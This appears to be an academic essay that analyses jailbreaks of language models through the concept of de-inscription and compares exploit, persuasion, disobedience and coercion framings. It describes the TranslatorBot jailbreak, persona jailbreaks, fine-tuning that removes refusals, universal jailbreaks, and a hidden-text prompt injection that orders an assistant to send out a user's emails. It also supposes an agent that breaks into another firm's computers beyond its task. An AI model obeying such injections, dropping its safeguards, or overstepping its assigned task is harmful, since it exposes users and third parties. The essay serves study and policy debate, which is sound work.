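Fortune describes a typical conversational jailbreak from 2023 called TranslatorBot. A user of the website Jailbreak Chat had sent it to Albert, who collected such prompts. The long prompt told the model to act as a translator, for instance from Greek to English, and could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. It did not change the model's weights, so anyone who wanted another forbidden answer in a new conversation had to paste it in again. This is evasion, and all four premises apply to it fairly easily.

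Retraining a downloaded model is tampering. Its owner can permanently remove the refusals by training it further on examples in which it complies with everything. The doorman objection does not apply here, because the owner changes the model rather than persuading it. Whether the owner has left a prescribed role depends on the licence, which may forbid this kind of change, permit it or not mention it. If the owner passes the altered copy on, its users are not leaving any role that the copy prescribes, because it answers whatever they ask. They are in much the same position as someone who buys a used pickup without knowing that a previous owner removed its emission controls.

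Paid testing is the strongest counterexample to the claim that jailbreaking is always de-inscription. According to the Taipei Times (2023), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme or a network of red teamers. Under either arrangement, a tester who defeats the safeguards and reports how he did it departs from the ordinary customer's role, but he keeps to another role that the company has written for him. If he sold his method to a fraudster instead of reporting it, he would depart from the tester's role as well.

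The same prompt to the same model can thus be de-inscription when a customer sends it and subscription when a tester does. An analyst has to know about the contract to tell which it is. What the Amazon researchers did is harder to classify without knowing what Anthropic had agreed to.

With a hidden instruction, the user has done nothing wrong. She might ask an assistant to summarise a web page whose author has added a line, in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to send him her emails. Wikipedia's *Prompt injection* defines this kind of attack as the use of innocuous-looking inputs to cause unintended behaviour, and explains it by the model's inability to distinguish its developer's instructions from other text. The term is loose, and Schneier on Security also uses it for cases where users type such instructions themselves.

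The user of the assistant stays in her role throughout, so the third premise is false of her. It doesn't fit the page's author very well either. Akrich and Latour's definition is about actors whom a device's designers anticipate, and the assistant's designers probably gave him no role beyond supplying something to read. His text did have a role, as material for a summary, but it worked as an order. In Akrich and Latour's vocabulary, a line of text can de-inscribe as readily as a person can, but the argument was about users, and the user here is the victim.

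An *AI agent* is a language model that other software runs repeatedly and equips with tools, so it can carry out long tasks by itself. Suppose a company sets an agent to find weaknesses in a practice network, and the agent breaks into another firm's computers to look for hints.

No user asked for this or tried to talk the agent into it, so it is not a jailbreak. It is still a case of de-inscription, because Akrich and Latour's definition includes nonhumans. An analyst could write the agent's antiprogram as "look for hints wherever they are". The term also covers the broken spring on the door in Paris, but the spring left its role merely by stopping work, while the agent does a great deal that nobody assigned to it. That difference is a reason to use the term with some care. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, quotes a warning by Lucy Suchman, who has long studied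 how people deal with machines, against ways of talking that "mystify" the agency of AI.

Her worry is about what Akrich and Latour's glossary calls *ascription*, the later step in which people decide where an activity came from. They may credit a machine, its engineers, the workers or chance. Saying that the agent left its prescribed role does not settle where its activity came from. The people who set up the test chose how to isolate the agent, and an inquiry can hold them to account for that whatever it concludes about the agent.

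So jailbreaking and de-inscription overlap, but neither includes all of the other. Ordinary conversational jailbreaks are de-inscription, and so is retraining a model against its licence. But a paid tester jailbreaks a model while keeping to his own role, and an agent can leave its role without anyone jailbreaking it.

### What the description explains

If the description is right for ordinary users, it should help explain some of what happens to language models. As with the hotel key, the terms explain nothing by themselves, but they point to people's reasons for complying, and those reasons explain some familiar complaints about safeguards.

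One complaint is that every patch seems to prompt new attempts. A patch blocks one way of getting an answer, but users still want the answer. It also gives people who jailbreak models as a game a new challenge. Shen and colleagues found a few accounts that revised their jailbreaks for months, as one would expect of people with a settled antiprogram.

But people do not always respond to new barriers with new tricks. At Orr Road in Charlotte, violations kept falling after the state fitted longer arms. The most likely reason for the difference is that a driver who misjudges a gap may die, whereas a user who misjudges a prompt wastes only a few seconds. A user who succeeds can also post the prompt for thousands of others. If this is correct, penalising failed attempts should reduce attempts more than patches do. A company could check by comparing the number of attempts it records after it starts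 suspending accounts with the number after it improves a classifier.

Another complaint is that stricter safeguards mostly trouble people who were doing nothing wrong. This follows from how rare jailbreaks are among ordinary requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million requests include 100 jailbreak attempts. A classifier stops 80 of them and also blocks 500 harmless requests. The company then lowers the threshold for blocking, and the classifier stops 90 attempts and blocks 2,000 harmless requests. For each additional jailbreak it stops, it blocks another 150 harmless requests.

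The people who sent those 1,500 requests had no antiprogram, but some of them may acquire one. A biologist who has had five reasonable questions refused now has a motive to look up a jailbreak, much as a trucker whose engine keeps losing power because of a faulty sensor has a motive to buy a delete tune. Some of the new attempts after a patch may come from people like her. If the developer assumes they all come from attackers and lowers the threshold again, more people like her will have a motive to try jailbreaks.

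It is also hard to tell harmful circumvention from harmless. The nurse and the car salesman sent the same words, and a novelist's request for a convincing poisoning may match a murderer's. Safeguards act on the text of a request, which often doesn't include the reason for it. Akrich and Latour's vocabulary has a similar limitation, since it classifies a departure by the role someone left rather than by what they wanted to do afterwards.

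## Other ways to describe a jailbreak

Calling a jailbreak de-inscription identifies the role that the user has left, but not how many other people can use the same method, how the method works on the model, or whether the user had a good reason for using it. Most people who write about jailbreaks use other terms. Security researchers call them exploits, and other writers compare them to persuasion, disobedience or domestic abuse.

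### An exploit

In computer security, an *exploit* uses a flaw in a system to do something its owner wants to prevent. Analysts usually look for an attacker, an *asset* the owner wants to protect, and a *threat*, which is the harm the attacker could do. With a language model, the asset may be an ability the developer withholds, such as finding flaws in other companies' software, and the threat may be a break-in at one of those companies.

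This description shows how far one discovery can spread. A driver who swerves round a speed bump gets only his own car past it. Other drivers can copy him, but each has to do the steering, and the trick works only where engineers left a similar gap. An AI company runs the same model for all its customers, so a prompt that works for one will probably work for many others until the company blocks it.

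*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares a universal jailbreak to "a reusable key". FAR.AI, a non-profit, tried 1,500 attacks, built from publicly known techniques, on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if the attack succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two. The search used only basic attacks, so finding none is weak evidence that a model is secure. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak for one of the two models for which the search had found none.

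An attacker can also try another model if the first one refuses. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore argues that everyone's security depends greatly on the weakest leading models that attackers can use. An analyst who studies one user and one device will miss this, much as the head of Latour's university would miss the drivers who had moved to the next street.

Security researchers also rate how bad the result could be. A gory story and a working cyberattack may both be answers that a model should withhold, and a user who gets either one has left the same role. Anthropic designed its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks so that each step from 0 to 4 is several times as serious as the one below. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that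 got a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get a 0 today, even though the user would depart from the script in the same way, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a similar rating for all companies to use. The rating has four components, each scored from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

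Describing a jailbreak as an exploit works less well when the system's owner is wrong. A biologist who looks up a jailbreak after five wrongful refusals counts as an attacker under this description. Her method might score 0 on Anthropic's scale, which has no negative numbers for jailbreaks that do some good. The exploit description also leaves out the kind of user the developer had in mind and how badly the biologist fits, both of which de-inscription reveals.

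### Persuasion and deception

A user who gets an answer by falsely claiming to be a nurse seems to have deceived the model, and one who gets it by arguing that a refusal is unreasonable seems to have persuaded it. Unlike de-inscription, both descriptions reflect that the method depends on what the user's words mean, but they also seem to imply that a model can hold beliefs and weigh reasons.

Recent research gives some support to the idea that models respond to argument. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) set language models against each other as persuaders and resisters. Without guidance, the persuaders repeated themselves and often failed. Giving them psychological strategies raised their success rate, in some cases considerably, but no strategy worked best in every context.

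Larger models and those trained to reason before answering are also harder to persuade, according to earlier findings cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as aids to legal decisions. But the study notes that most work of this kind concerns factual questions or open questions of morals and policy. Changing a model's answer about a disputed fact may be quite different from getting it to drop a refusal.

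*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) came closer to testing refusals. The researchers had a language model write 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule. Some requests served as a control and involved a fair rule. The rest involved a rule that did not deserve to be obeyed, for instance because the authority behind it was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or unfairly applied, or the user had a good reason for an exception. One user was a journalist censored by an authoritarian government. The researchers discarded cases in which a reasonable person could have defended a rule meant to be indefensible.

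Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to models from seven families. The models refused 75.4% of the requests about rules that did not deserve obedience. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason for breaking the rule, but this did not stop them from refusing. The researchers conclude that models' refusals are largely separate from their ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate.

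If this is right, "persuasion" is an imprecise word for what happens in a jailbreak. Someone open to persuasion will sometimes accept a bad argument, but is generally more likely to accept a good one. The models in the study often recognised a good reason and refused anyway, while jailbreakers get answers with flimsy pretexts. However, the users in the study gave their reasons in a single message without evidence, so some refusals may have been sensible precautions against lying. Another language model classified the responses and may have misjudged some of them.

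Describing a jailbreak as deception raises a further problem, because a person who has been deceived believes something false. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that it makes little sense to say that a chatbot literally has beliefs or intentions. They compare it to an improvising actor who continues whatever part the conversation has given him. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to think of an object and then try to guess it in twenty questions. If the user gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it never had a particular object in mind.

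Shanahan and his colleagues were discussing whether chatbots deceive people, but their reasoning also applies when a person lies to a chatbot. On their view, a false claim to be a nurse changes the scene, and the model continues as a helpful assistant would when talking to a nurse. This explanation doesn't require the model to have believed the claim. They wrote in 2023 and focused on models before safety training, so their account may fit later models less well.

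For many purposes, the dispute about belief doesn't matter. A developer can predict that a false credential will sometimes work without knowing whether the model believed it. But someone who focuses on a single conversation can miss how easily other users can copy the lie. Persuasion, like the comparison with a doorman, fits only some jailbreaks.

### Disobedience

A jailbreak can also be an act of disobedience or resistance. Unlike de-inscription, this description raises the question of whether the rule deserved obedience.

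There are few detailed arguments for a right to jailbreak language models. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) sets one out without endorsing it. On this view, jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the virtual private networks (VPNs) that people under repressive governments use to get round internet censorship. Adults can write a radical pamphlet in Microsoft Word without anyone expecting Microsoft to check it, so, the argument goes, a company that makes language models should not decide what adults may read.

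Ball and Hackemann are themselves concerned that developers can use the same methods to make a model withhold bomb-making instructions or historical facts, which makes the argument harder to dismiss. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots will not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In terms of scripts, training a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen Square is the same kind of inscription as training it to refuse questions about nerve agents.

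The four questions about authority, harm, other remedies and openness separate these cases. Someone in China who gets a chatbot to describe the massacre is breaking a rule made by a government that voters cannot remove. The answer harms nobody, though the user may get into trouble for asking. Western models are not available there, and a user who conceals the question has good reason to fear an unfair penalty, so this user seems justified. A person who gets instructions for a nerve agent exposes others to a terrible risk without their consent, and has no legitimate need, so the question of other remedies does not arise. Even someone who doubts a company's authority to make rules for the public should accept a rule against giving out these instructions.

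The biologist's case is again harder to judge. A company is entitled to decide what it sells, and she may be able to apply for verified access or use another model. If she has tried those and still cannot do her work, a jailbreak that gets her a harmless answer seems excusable. Posting the method online would be harder to excuse, because other people could use it to get harmful answers.

Openness therefore carries different risks here. Publishing a jailbreak lets others check the safeguards, much as publishing OpenAPS let others check the patients' work. But anyone who copied OpenAPS mostly took the risk on themselves, while people who copy a jailbreak may put strangers at risk. The responsible approach is usually to tell the developer first, which may be difficult. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the company that makes the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak that had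 produced instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the only reply was automated.

Critics of a general right to circumvent safeguards can also argue that it would help terrorists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models. Ball and Hackemann want to keep safeguards because of such dangers and because of reported suicides that they link to missing or faulty safeguards. They would rather prevent censorship through independent audits, competing models and better public education than through such a right.

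The comparison with VPNs is also imperfect. A VPN mostly gives people access to material already published, whereas a jailbroken model can do new work, such as writing an attack on a particular company's computers. And a jailbreak is poor insurance, since the developer can disable it with an update.

Many jailbreakers are curious or playing, so "disobedience" is the wrong word for much of what they do. Someone who wants a silly story may have no opinion about the rule he is breaking. Judging whether a rule is fair also doesn't help an engineer understand why a prompt worked.

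### Coercion

Some jailbreakers claim to be freeing the model as well as its users. Ackles and Whitson (2026), in *Blind Compliance*, reject this claim for *persona-based* jailbreaks, in which a user gives the model a made-up identity that will agree to what the model would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaking an iPhone gives its owner access to parts of the phone that were already there. They argue that a persona-based jailbreak creates a version of the trained model with a new identity that somebody else has prescribed, rather than uncovering a "true" technology.

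They base this partly on Shanahan and colleagues, who had discussed users who got chatbots to make threats or use abusive language. Shanahan and colleagues accept that such outbursts show something about the underlying model, which has learned from text containing every sort of human behaviour and can play unpleasant characters. But they deny that the outbursts reveal a hidden being with plans of its own, since with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down".

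This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a jailbreak reveals the real model. It works less well against someone who means only that a jailbreak makes more of the model's abilities available. Safety training and classifiers do withhold some abilities, and a user who gets past them can use some of those, so the comparison with the iPhone holds in that limited sense.

Ackles and Whitson compare some jailbreaks to *coercive control*, a term researchers on domestic abuse use for a pattern in which one person dominates another over time, often without physical violence. They argue that models are "relational agents", meaning that models and their users act on each other. In their view, training on human ratings leaves models vulnerable in these exchanges, and some jailbreakers exploit this with the techniques of a controlling partner. They cite experiments by Nass and colleagues as evidence that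 relations with machines can be social. People in these experiments were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even though they knew that a computer has no self.

This description draws attention to what the user does during the conversation. The term "de-inscription" doesn't distinguish between politely claiming a false credential and trying at length to dominate the model, and a security tester may look only at whether the model produced the forbidden answer. Ackles and Whitson add that the conversation is part of the exploit, so the user is not just using an exploit to reach a technology.

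One objection is that coercion needs a victim. Someone who forces a door open does not coerce the door, and if a model has no experiences or interests, a jailbreak overcomes nobody's will. Ackles and Whitson reply that their argument does not depend on whether models are conscious, which they regard as unsettled. They argue only that the interaction re-enacts the structure of coercive control. They make no claims about the intentions or moral character of jailbreakers.

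The reply succeeds as a defence of the comparison. A theatre audience can recognise an abusive marriage on stage without believing that one actor is abusing the other. But the example also shows that resembling abuse is not enough to make an act wrong. To condemn the jailbreak, a critic would have to show either that the model has interests, which Ackles and Whitson leave open, or that the practice harms people. Users who practise dominating a chatbot may become more inclined to dominate people. The experiments by Nass and colleagues do not settle this, because they show people applying social habits to computers but do not show whether people learn new habits from them. A researcher would have to follow users over time to find out.

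The role-play account is also a problem for the coercion description. If a model has no true self, the polite assistant is also a role, one the developer assigned through training and instructions. A jailbreaker who imposes a different role does what the developer has already done, so imposing a role can't be enough to make a jailbreak wrong. That must depend on how the user imposes the role or what he wants it for.

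The description covers only some jailbreaks, since a disguised request involves no real relationship. It is also a poor guide to how dangerous a jailbreak is. One user might bully a model for hours to get a harmless story, while another might get help with a serious crime by asking one polite question.

### Repairs, blame and policy

The exploit description is most useful to an engineer who has to fix a flaw. It directs attention to how a method works, how many kinds of request it unlocks and which other models share the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to copy the system for reporting flaws in ordinary software. Since 1988 a coordination centre in the United States has taken such reports, alerted the affected companies and published the details once those companies have fixed the flaw. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require secrecy from participants in their bounty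 programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open.

Google has argued that such programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Each may be right about a different kind of repair. Anthropic trained a classifier against the Amazon researchers' method in under three weeks, but no company has found a quick way to make a model respond to true stories and not to false ones. An engineer working on that larger problem also needs to think about persuasion.

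Describing a jailbreak as deception is more useful for assigning blame to the user. If someone poses as a nurse to find out how to poison a relative, a court can treat the lie as evidence of his intent without deciding whether the model believed him. Blaming the model for being gullible would be a mistake, because it would shift blame away from both the liar and the company. The company's share of the blame depends on what it knew about the flaw and how long it left it unfixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason to ignore reports of flaws, because a written record could help somebody sue them for negligence.

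Policymakers need to judge how severe a jailbreak is, as well as which rules deserve obedience. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them. Anthropic was defending its own product, but testers at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system they tried, which supports its point. A government that treated every jailbreak as an emergency would have to ban all these systems. Governments also need a remedy that fits the threat. The Department of Commerce barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5, as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports, although jailbreaks work equally well for Americans.

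Lawmakers can't use a severity score to decide when users should be free to get round a refusal, and the law on phones is little help. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that the US copyright ban on breaking technical locks is unlikely to cover a generative model's output, which the company shares freely with users, or weights that anyone can download. An exemption modelled on the one for phones would therefore probably change little. Jailbreakers, including researchers who test safeguards without permission, more directly risk losing their accounts for breaking the company's usage policy. Lawmakers could protect those who report a jailbreak privately to its developer without protecting everyone who posts one online.
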